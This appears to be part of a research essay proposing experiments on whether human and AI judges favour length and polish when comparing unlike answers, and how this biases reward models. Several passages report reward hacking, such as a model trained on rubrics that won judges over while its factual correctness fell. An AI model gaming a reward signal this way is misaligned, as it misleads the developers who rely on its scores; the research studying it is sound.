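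One test measures whether reward models adjust to the style and length a prompt calls for. A model that ignored the prompt would be right 50 percent of the time when choosing between two answers and 25 percent when picking the best of four. The best of 24 reward models scored 69.97 percent with two answers and 49.27 percent with four. Reward models therefore use the prompt, but they often fail to adjust to the style and length it calls for. The test doesn't separate length from other aspects of style. Language models wrote most of the material, and people checked a fifth of it.

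### Choosing between answers and rating them

The research on shoppers suggested that side-by-side choices favor attributes that are easy to compare. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found something similar when language models were the judges. They had four models judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, then rewrote each losing answer without changing its facts. One rewrite made the answer more assertive, another made its language denser and more elaborate, and a third made it more flattering.

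| Share of verdicts that switched to the rewritten answer | Side by side | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Ratings may look steadier partly because they are coarse. The language models rated answers from 1 to 7, and a small improvement in style may not change the number. In a second experiment with answers of equal quality, the models gave both answers the same rating in 85 to 93 percent of cases. When asked to choose between the answers, the same models declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent.

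But coarseness is only part of the explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also paired answers that followed all three of a prompt's formatting instructions with answers that broke one, two or all of them. Side-by-side choices and ratings both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer was more assertive, the choices became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the ratings stayed about as accurate.

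Rating answers separately can also produce better training data. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a Llama model score answers from 0 to 9, either one at a time or two together, then turned each set of scores into pairs and trained a system on them with DPO. The system trained on separate scores averaged 43.45 points across five benchmarks, compared with 41.47 for the one trained on side-by-side scores. Adding explanations and detailed guidelines for each task to the side-by-side method lowered the average to 40.33. The researchers suspect that two answers at once may be too much text for the judge. A cross-task comparison would also add a second prompt.

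These results come from AI judges, and the evidence from people is more mixed. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each of two answers from 0 to 4 and then chose between them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the annotators' choices and the differences in their ratings. But the annotators saw both answers while rating them and probably tried to be consistent, so this doesn't show that people judge the same way with both methods.

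Ratings also lose information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5 percent of cases. These preferences may have reflected small but real differences in quality, or features such as formatting. Early experiments by Wang and colleagues suggested that turning human ratings into pairs gave weaker training data than asking for choices directly, whereas He and colleagues found the opposite with an AI judge.

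The best reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0 percent on RewardBench, and the best trained on choices scored 92.7 percent. But scores from rating-based models are easier to compare across prompts. They usually lie between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Scores from the best choice-based model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rating-based models for filtering data. However, people may still have rated each answer relative to others of its kind.

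### Why unlike pairs might reduce the bias

Cross-task comparison could also make judges rely less on length. Two answers to the same prompt often say nearly the same thing, so length may be the most obvious difference between them. A program and a letter of condolence differ in many ways, which gives the judge other reasons to prefer one. The judge may also discount the difference in length, since people don't expect the letter to be as long as the program.

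Some evidence supports the idea that a feature matters more when little else differs, but only for formatting, not for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that list formatting was much more strongly linked to people's choices in the rewritten pairs than in ordinary training data. They suggest that people noticed the lists more because the rewriting had isolated them. The link with length hardly changed, and the link with jargon became weaker.

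The experiment with broken instructions also seems to support the argument, because assertive wording misled the AI judges less when the other answer was clearly better. Sun and colleagues expect wider gaps in quality across prompts, so a proxy might decide fewer cross-task choices. But judges can make fewer wrong choices without giving the proxy less weight. In Xing's model, if the long answer has a default advantage of 0.3 and attention is 0.2, a judge picks the short answer 47.5 percent of the time when it is 1 point better and 57 percent of the time when it is 3 points better. The ratio of the default advantage to attention is the same in both cases, so a reward model that could measure both quality and length would learn the same relative weights.

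Discounting length by task may also achieve less than it appears to. Suppose a judge considers 150 words normal for a letter and 600 normal for a program, but likes answers that are long for their kind. The judge is then drawn to a 300-word letter over a 900-word program, because the letter is twice its normal length and the program is one and a half times its own. A reward model that sees the prompts could learn the same preference, and training would then lengthen both letters and programs. Discounting keeps the judge from favoring programs as a group, but a prompt constant could have absorbed that bias anyway, and the judge still passes on the preference that affects how the system writes.

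Judges may not reliably discount length. The experiments on court cases and public causes suggest that people adjust their standards less when they compare two different kinds of thing. AI judges may not discount length even when told to. In their test of formatting instructions, Tripathi and colleagues told the language models to ignore length, but the models' side-by-side choices still favored the wordier of two equally good answers.

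Human judges may respond better to such instructions. The HelpSteer2 annotators were told to choose the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied, and the systems trained directly on their choices wrote shorter answers than before. Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of leaving out that rule, so something else may explain the shorter answers. The rule would also be hard to apply to answers from different tasks, because a judge would first have to decide that a program and a letter were tied in everything but length.

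## An experiment that would test the hypothesis

Existing studies don't settle whether judges rely more on length and polish when they compare dissimilar answers. Researchers could test this by having people judge the same answers in similar and dissimilar pairs, then training reward models on their choices. The two-stage design below is a proposal, but researchers have already used most of its parts.

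### Eight versions of each answer

Correctness, length and polish have to vary independently across the answers. For each prompt, researchers would prepare eight answers, one for each combination of right or wrong, long or short, and polished or plain. The prompts could cover four kinds of task: correcting a program, writing a letter of condolence, summarizing a post and planning a trip. Fifteen prompts of each kind would give 60 prompts and 480 answers.

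Each wrong answer would contain one serious error that a careful reader can find. The program might crash on an empty file, the letter might offer condolences for a mother's death when the father died, the summary might mix up two people, and the travel plan might schedule a museum visit after closing time. Tripathi and colleagues used automatic checks to confirm which formatting instructions their answers broke, and researchers could likewise run each program on test files. All the judges should know some programming, because otherwise many couldn't find the program's error.

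Short answers would have about 150 words and long ones about 300 for every task. If programs were usually longer than letters, a preference for programs could look like a preference for length. The extra words should only repeat or rephrase the rest of the answer, because a judge who picks a longer answer for its additional information isn't using a shallow proxy.

Language models can write most of the versions, but they often change more than one feature at a time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to improve one attribute, leave the others alone and check the result. *DynaCF* (2026) adds automatic checks that reject a version if it shares too few words with the original or, for some subjects, changes the numbers in it. Features also seem harder to remove than to add. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model graded simple rewrites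 at 9.4 out of 10 for adding a feature but 8.0 for removing one, although a more guided method raised the score for removal to 9.3. People who take no other part in the experiment should check every version before the judges see it.

### Three kinds of pair

Researchers would assign each judge at random to one of three groups. In the same-prompt group, judges would compare two answers to the same prompt. In the one-task group, they would compare answers to different prompts of the same kind, such as two requests for condolence letters. In the different-task group, they would compare answers to different kinds of prompts, such as a letter and a program. Each answer would appear equally often in every group, so the groups would differ only in how the answers are paired.

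Each judge would stay in one arm, because Kivetz and Simonson found that extra weight on a shared attribute can carry over to later choices. A computer would pick the pairs at random and decide which answer appears on the left. To hide the purpose, researchers would tell judges only that the study is about AI answers. They would ask, "Which answer is better?" and, unlike Bansal and colleagues, would not list any criteria.

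Judges would also say whether the answer they chose is much better or slightly better. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments, they picked the same side 73.9 percent of the time if they had first called it much better and 58.6 percent if they had called it slightly better. This gives developers a reason to keep only the strong preferences. The experiment could test whether length affects strong preferences more than slight ones, as Kivetz and Simonson's finding about easy choices suggests.

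For the last few pairs, judges would explain their choices. Raters who see the stated criteria but not the answers would score how abstract each criterion is, as in Johnson's experiments. Researchers could check whether judges mention usefulness more as length increasingly influences their choices.

### Three explanations for the same mistake

The most informative pairs contain a correct short answer and a wrong long one. Even if judges chose the correct answer less often in the different-task arm, they might still be using the same criteria but making more random mistakes or overlooking the error.

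To separate these explanations, researchers would fit the following model to the choices in each arm:

log odds of choosing A = task preference + c × correctness + l × length + p × polish

Correctness is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct and 0 otherwise. Length and polish work the same way. Judges give the three features weights c, l and p. The first term accounts for any general preference for one kind of task, such as programs over letters.

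Suppose c is 1.6 and l is 0.5 in the one-task arm, and the answers are equally polished. The log odds of choosing the correct short answer over the wrong long one are then 1.1, which is a probability of about 75 percent. The table shows three ways this probability could fall to 65 percent in the different-task arm. All the numbers are invented.

| | c | l | Correct short over wrong long | Correct long over wrong short | Long over short, both correct |
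|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 1.6 | 0.5 | 75% | 89% | 62% |
| Different tasks, more noise | 0.90 | 0.28 | 65% | 77% | 57% |
| Different tasks, length counts for more | 1.6 | 0.98 | 65% | 93% | 73% |
| Different tasks, judges overlook errors | 1.12 | 0.5 | 65% | 83% | 62% |

The other pairs show which explanation is right. If judges give length more weight, they will choose a correct long answer over a wrong short one more often than before. They will do so less often if their choices are noisier or they overlook errors. When both answers are correct, judges who only overlook errors will choose the long one as often as before.

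A formal test would fit two models to the data. The first multiplies all the weights in an arm by a single number, which is roughly the effect of noise, and the second lets each weight change separately. If the second fits significantly better, the relative weights have changed.

Overlooked errors also change the relative weights and could do the same damage to a reward model, but they may have nothing to do with comparing different tasks. A judge who sees two letters to the same colleague, one about a mother and the other about a father, has a good reason to check the request. Judges in the different-task and one-task arms see only one of the letters, so they don't get this clue. That makes the one-task arm a fairer comparison for the different-task arm than the same-prompt arm is.

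Another group of people would rate single answers from 1 to 7. If errors have little effect on these ratings and on choices in both cross-prompt arms, the likely cause is that judges have no other answer to the same prompt for comparison. If errors have less effect only in the different-task arm, judges may be missing them because they have more to take in, or noticing them but caring less. After the final pair, researchers could ask whether either answer contained an error. A judge who reports the error but chose the answer containing it must have given more weight to something else.

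### How many judgments the first stage needs

To detect a fall from 75 to 65 percent, the number of independent judgments needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.75 − 0.65)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent and the 0.84 to a power of 80 percent, so the study would detect a fall of this size four times out of five. The formula gives 325, and a slightly more exact version gives about 330.

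One person's judgments are not independent, because someone who likes long answers will tend to like them every time. If each person judges ten such pairs and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, researchers have to multiply the required number of judgments by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. They then need about 620 judgments per arm, from 62 people.

The pairs in which both answers are correct need a similar sample, because detecting a rise from 62 to 73 percent takes about 310 independent judgments per arm. Each person could therefore judge ten pairs of each of these two types and five that compare a correct long answer with a wrong short one. Polish can vary at random within all of these pairs, so the same choices also help estimate how much weight people give it.

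This comes to 186 people and 4,650 judgments for the three arms, plus the group that rates single answers. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal work, lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents. At that speed, the 4,650 judgments would take about 150 hours.

A study of this size could miss a small shift. Detecting a fall from 75 to 70 percent would take about 1,250 independent judgments per arm. Results may also vary between prompts, so 60 prompts are better than six with ten times as many judgments on each.

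### Training reward models on the choices

In the second stage, researchers would train reward models on the same number of choices from each arm, perhaps 5,000, and use more prompts than in the first stage. The answers would again vary independently in correctness, length and polish. In ordinary data, a reward model may learn to favor length because longer answers are often more complete. In this data, it would be unlikely to do so unless the judges themselves favored length.

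If 5,000 human choices are too few, researchers could program simulated judges with the weights they measured in each arm and generate 40,000 labels, as many as Sun and colleagues used. Unlike the judges in that study, these would change their criteria depending on which options were paired. But they would reproduce only the features that the first stage measured.

Choices between different tasks could produce a worse reward model just because they are noisier. Researchers should therefore train one control model on same-prompt choices, with enough labels reversed at random that two judges agree only as often as in the different-task arm. With forced choices, reversing one label in ten would roughly reproduce the 7-point drop that Bansal and colleagues found for summaries. If the model trained on different tasks does worse than this control, noise alone does not explain the difference.

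Developers would probably mix cross-task comparisons with ordinary ones, so researchers could train more models in which a tenth, a third or half of the labels come from the different-task arm. This would test the earlier worked example's rough assumption that a reward model averages its judges' weights in proportion to the number of labels.

All the models would then score new pairs of answers to the same prompt in which the better answer is less polished, such as a correct but plain program and a polished one that crashes. Sharing a prompt makes the test fair because any prompt constant cancels. Researchers could also measure the part of each score that doesn't depend on the prompt, which should grow if a model has learned to reward length regardless of the prompt.

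A reward model's scores on a fixed set of pairs don't establish what an AI system will do when it optimizes those scores. For example, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

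Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish a reward model repair that works from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers true quality. None of 30 published works on such repairs reported the evidence needed to tell them apart. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two AI systems, using best-of-N sampling or full training, and tracking several features at once.

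For the second test, two AI systems would each write 256 answers to every new prompt. Each reward model would pick the best answer out of 4, out of 32 and out of all 256. People who don't know which reward model made the choice would check whether the selected answers are correct. Researchers would also record the answers' length, polish, confidence and flattery. If the hypothesis is right, the reward model trained on different tasks should select longer, more polished answers that are correct less often than those selected by the noise-matched control, and the gap should grow as the models choose from more answers.

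### What each result would mean

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The relative weights are the same in all three arms | Any criterion shift is too small for the study to detect, and the first link fails for these tasks |
| All weights shrink by the same factor in the different-task arm | Different tasks add noise, which more labels can overcome |
| Correctness counts for less in both cross-prompt arms and in single ratings | Judges miss errors when they have no rival answer, whether or not the tasks differ |
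| Length or polish counts for more only in the different-task arm | Judges shift towards shallow proxies, which supports the first two links |
| Length and polish count for less in the different-task arm | The hypothesis is wrong about the direction, and cross-task comparisons could reduce the bias |
| Judges shift, but the reward model does no worse than the noise-matched control | The third link fails |
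| The reward model prefers polished errors, but best-of-N answers are as good as the control's | The fourth link fails, at least for the values of N tested |
| Judges shift, the reward model prefers polished errors, and best-of-N answers get longer and less often correct | The whole chain holds |

The weight of length could rise while the weight of polish stays the same or falls, because length is easier than polish to compare between a program and a letter. That result would support the hypothesis for length only.

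Judges giving more abstract reasons would not by itself count for or against the hypothesis. If they mention usefulness more often but give the same relative weights to correctness, length and polish, then Johnson's finding extends to AI answers, but the change in their reasons does not harm the training data.

A statistically significant shift might still be too small to change which answer wins. In the earlier worked example, a reward model ranked the worse program first only when judges gave polish far more weight than usual. The second stage would show whether the shift does change the ranking.

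### Asking how well each answer does its own task

Researchers could test remedies by adding different-task arms, each with one change. A remedy works if it restores the relative weights found in the one-task arm. The simplest remedy is to ask which answer did its own task better, instead of "Which answer is better?" Bansal and colleagues used such an instruction but had no comparison group without it.

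Evidence from another kind of task suggests that wording alone has a limited effect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people choose between two routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. Some were asked which route they preferred, others which had better immediate outcomes, and others which reflected better decision-making. With nine people per question, asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the intended standard, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect.

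Training people had a much clearer effect. In groups of ten, participants learned to calculate the standard, worked through an example and practiced with feedback. When other people took the same training but then judged routes in an unfamiliar setting, only the simpler of the two standards carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the other was too tiring to apply. For comparisons of AI answers, a few practice pairs with feedback might therefore work better than a new question, as long as the standard is simple.

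Language models respond to a stated criterion. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents pairs of answers in which the better one depends on the criterion. A small reward model matched the reference labels 51 percent of the time without the criterion and 87 percent with it.

The gain is smaller when the prompt already makes the goal fairly clear. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested models on choosing the best of four answers. Adding one sentence about what matters for the type of task raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7 to 74.7 percent. Accuracy rose by 12 points in mathematics, where the criteria were valid reasoning and an accurate result, and by 3.3 points in safety, where the criterion was refusing harmful requests. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI and wrote the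 criteria before collecting any data.

### Task-specific rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. A judge could score the program against one rubric and the letter against another, then compare the percentages. The judge wouldn't need a criterion that fits both, but whoever writes the rubrics would have to make 80 percent on one mean the same as 80 percent on the other.

Yang and colleagues compared rubric scoring with direct choice in a study of 51 practicing lawyers. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Lawyers choosing directly between two answers picked the higher-quality one 66.9 percent of the time, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring one answer took a median of 4.7 minutes, and scoring two took about five times as long as choosing between them directly. On a given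 criterion, the better and worse answers got the same points about three quarters of the time.

However, the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the worse answer to reverse the difference in length and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that length accounted for about 66 percent of direct choice's advantage over guessing. Removing that share from the overall result would leave direct choice at about 56 percent, close to the figure for rubrics. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since good legal work often covers more exceptions. All the comparisons were also between answers to the same prompt, so they did not test whether rubrics help with unlike tasks.

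Rubrics can even encourage length. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to satisfy rubrics for medical questions and had language models judge the answers. Judges with the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same kind of judges without rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

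One likely cause is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, such as a fact or a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are much easier to list than every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies a related weakness in rubrics that add up points, where an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. In the proposed experiment, a program that crashes should therefore fail whatever else it gets right.

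Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, make padding costly. They divide an answer into units of about a sentence and have a language model match each one to the rubric. If several sentences cover the same criterion, they share the credit for it, so repetition earns little. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and recall is the share of the rubric's weight that the answer covers. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two. With equal weights, it is

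reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a letter covers 80 percent of its rubric, but only 40 percent of its sentences are necessary and correct. It scores 0.53. If the writer cuts padding until 80 percent of the sentences are necessary and correct, the score rises to 0.80. A rubric that measured only coverage would give both versions the same score.

When Ryu and colleagues trained a language model on medical questions with coverage as the only reward, its answers beat the original model's in 10.6 percent of comparisons. When the reward also included precision, the answers won 68.0 percent and were 2.6 times shorter, while covering about as much of the rubrics. A version of this experiment with human judges could ask them to cross out unnecessary sentences before scoring.

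More detailed guidance can also make results worse. He and colleagues got worse training data when they gave an AI judge fine-grained guidelines. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), checklists brought two language models closer to human judgments but moved a third model further away.

Some developers learn the rubrics from human choices instead of writing them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that such rubrics predicted experts' choices between research reports with 65.7 percent accuracy, while two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time. But if the experts chose partly by length, the learned rubrics could also favor length, through criteria that seem more legitimate. Rubrics for the experiment should therefore come from people who haven't seen the choices.

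### Anchored ratings

Judges could also rate each answer beside fixed examples, or anchors, that show what a 1, a 3 and a 5 look like for its task. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, combined ratings with comparisons in a study of 150 Chinese paintings in three genres. Five experts for each genre rated its paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. The experts agreed more in their comparisons (0.795) than in their ratings (0.697), on a measure where 1 means all experts rank the paintings identically.

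The comparisons were only between paintings of the same kind, so they couldn't establish how a landscape compares with a figure painting, just as same-prompt comparisons can't determine the prompt constant. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to rank the paintings, and used the ratings on which experts closely agreed as anchors to place them on a common scale. They calculated the scores with two formulas, and the results differed by an average of 0.157 points with the anchors and 0.282 without them.

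For AI training, this suggests comparing programs with programs and letters with letters, then connecting the two scales with a few ratings that judges largely agree on, so that nobody has to compare a program with a letter. The weak point is the common scale, because different experts rated each kind of painting, and a 4 for a landscape may not mean the same as a 4 for a figure painting. Letter ratings could have the same problem if judges rate letters against other letters, which would matter mainly for filtering a mixed pool of answers.

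Anchors help language models only slightly. Lail and Markham found that showing GPT-5.4 one scored example raised its accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and an example from another type of task could help as much as one from the same type. Once they averaged eight scores for each answer, the example made no difference. The example seems to have made the model use the scale more consistently without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones.

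### Pairing only similar prompts

The one-task arm already tests a simple form of this remedy. If its relative weights match those of the same-prompt arm and only the different-task arm's weights differ, developers could avoid most of the shift by comparing letters with letters, though they would lose the information that connects letters with programs. Adding pairs of intermediate similarity, such as a letter of condolence and an email of apology, would show whether the weights change gradually and whether the similarity weighting in relative preference optimization reduces the influence of the right pairs.

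Similar prompts may not help if judges struggle mainly because they have so much to read. That may have been the main difficulty when Bansal and colleagues asked judges to compare summaries of different posts.

Researchers who test this remedy on existing data would also have to control for the gap in quality between the answers in each pair. He et al. found that pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points, on a scale from 0 to 9, gave the best training data. If similar prompts produce more such pairs, they could seem better for that reason alone. The eight-version design avoids this problem because every arm contains the same combinations of right and wrong answers.

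### Repeating the experiment with language models as judges

Developers often use language models to label training data, so it is worth also running every arm with them. A model can judge each pair in both orders, and thousands of extra pairs cost little. The extra pairs could reveal shifts too small to detect with 62 people per arm.

Averaging repeated answers from one model reduces random error. In Lail and Markham's tests, averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7 to 81.5 percent. But these answers are not independent. They resemble one person's repeated judgments more than a crowd's, so the experiment needs several different models.

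The single ratings need particular care. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when models rated the same answer ten times, at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most common rating. Good answers often scored above 8 out of 10, and worse answers scored only slightly lower. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing only the design of the rating scale moved about 20 percent of texts into a different category. Researchers should therefore repeat the ratings on at least one other scale before concluding that a model overlooks errors in single answers.

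Results from language models can't replace those from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges picked the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. In the legal study, GPT-5.4 and the lawyers often ranked the three levels of quality differently, with an average correlation of 0.375 when both made direct comparisons. If only the AI judges shifted towards length, developers who use them to compare unlike answers would still have a problem, but they would have to explain it by how language models judge rather than by the research on shoppers and juries.
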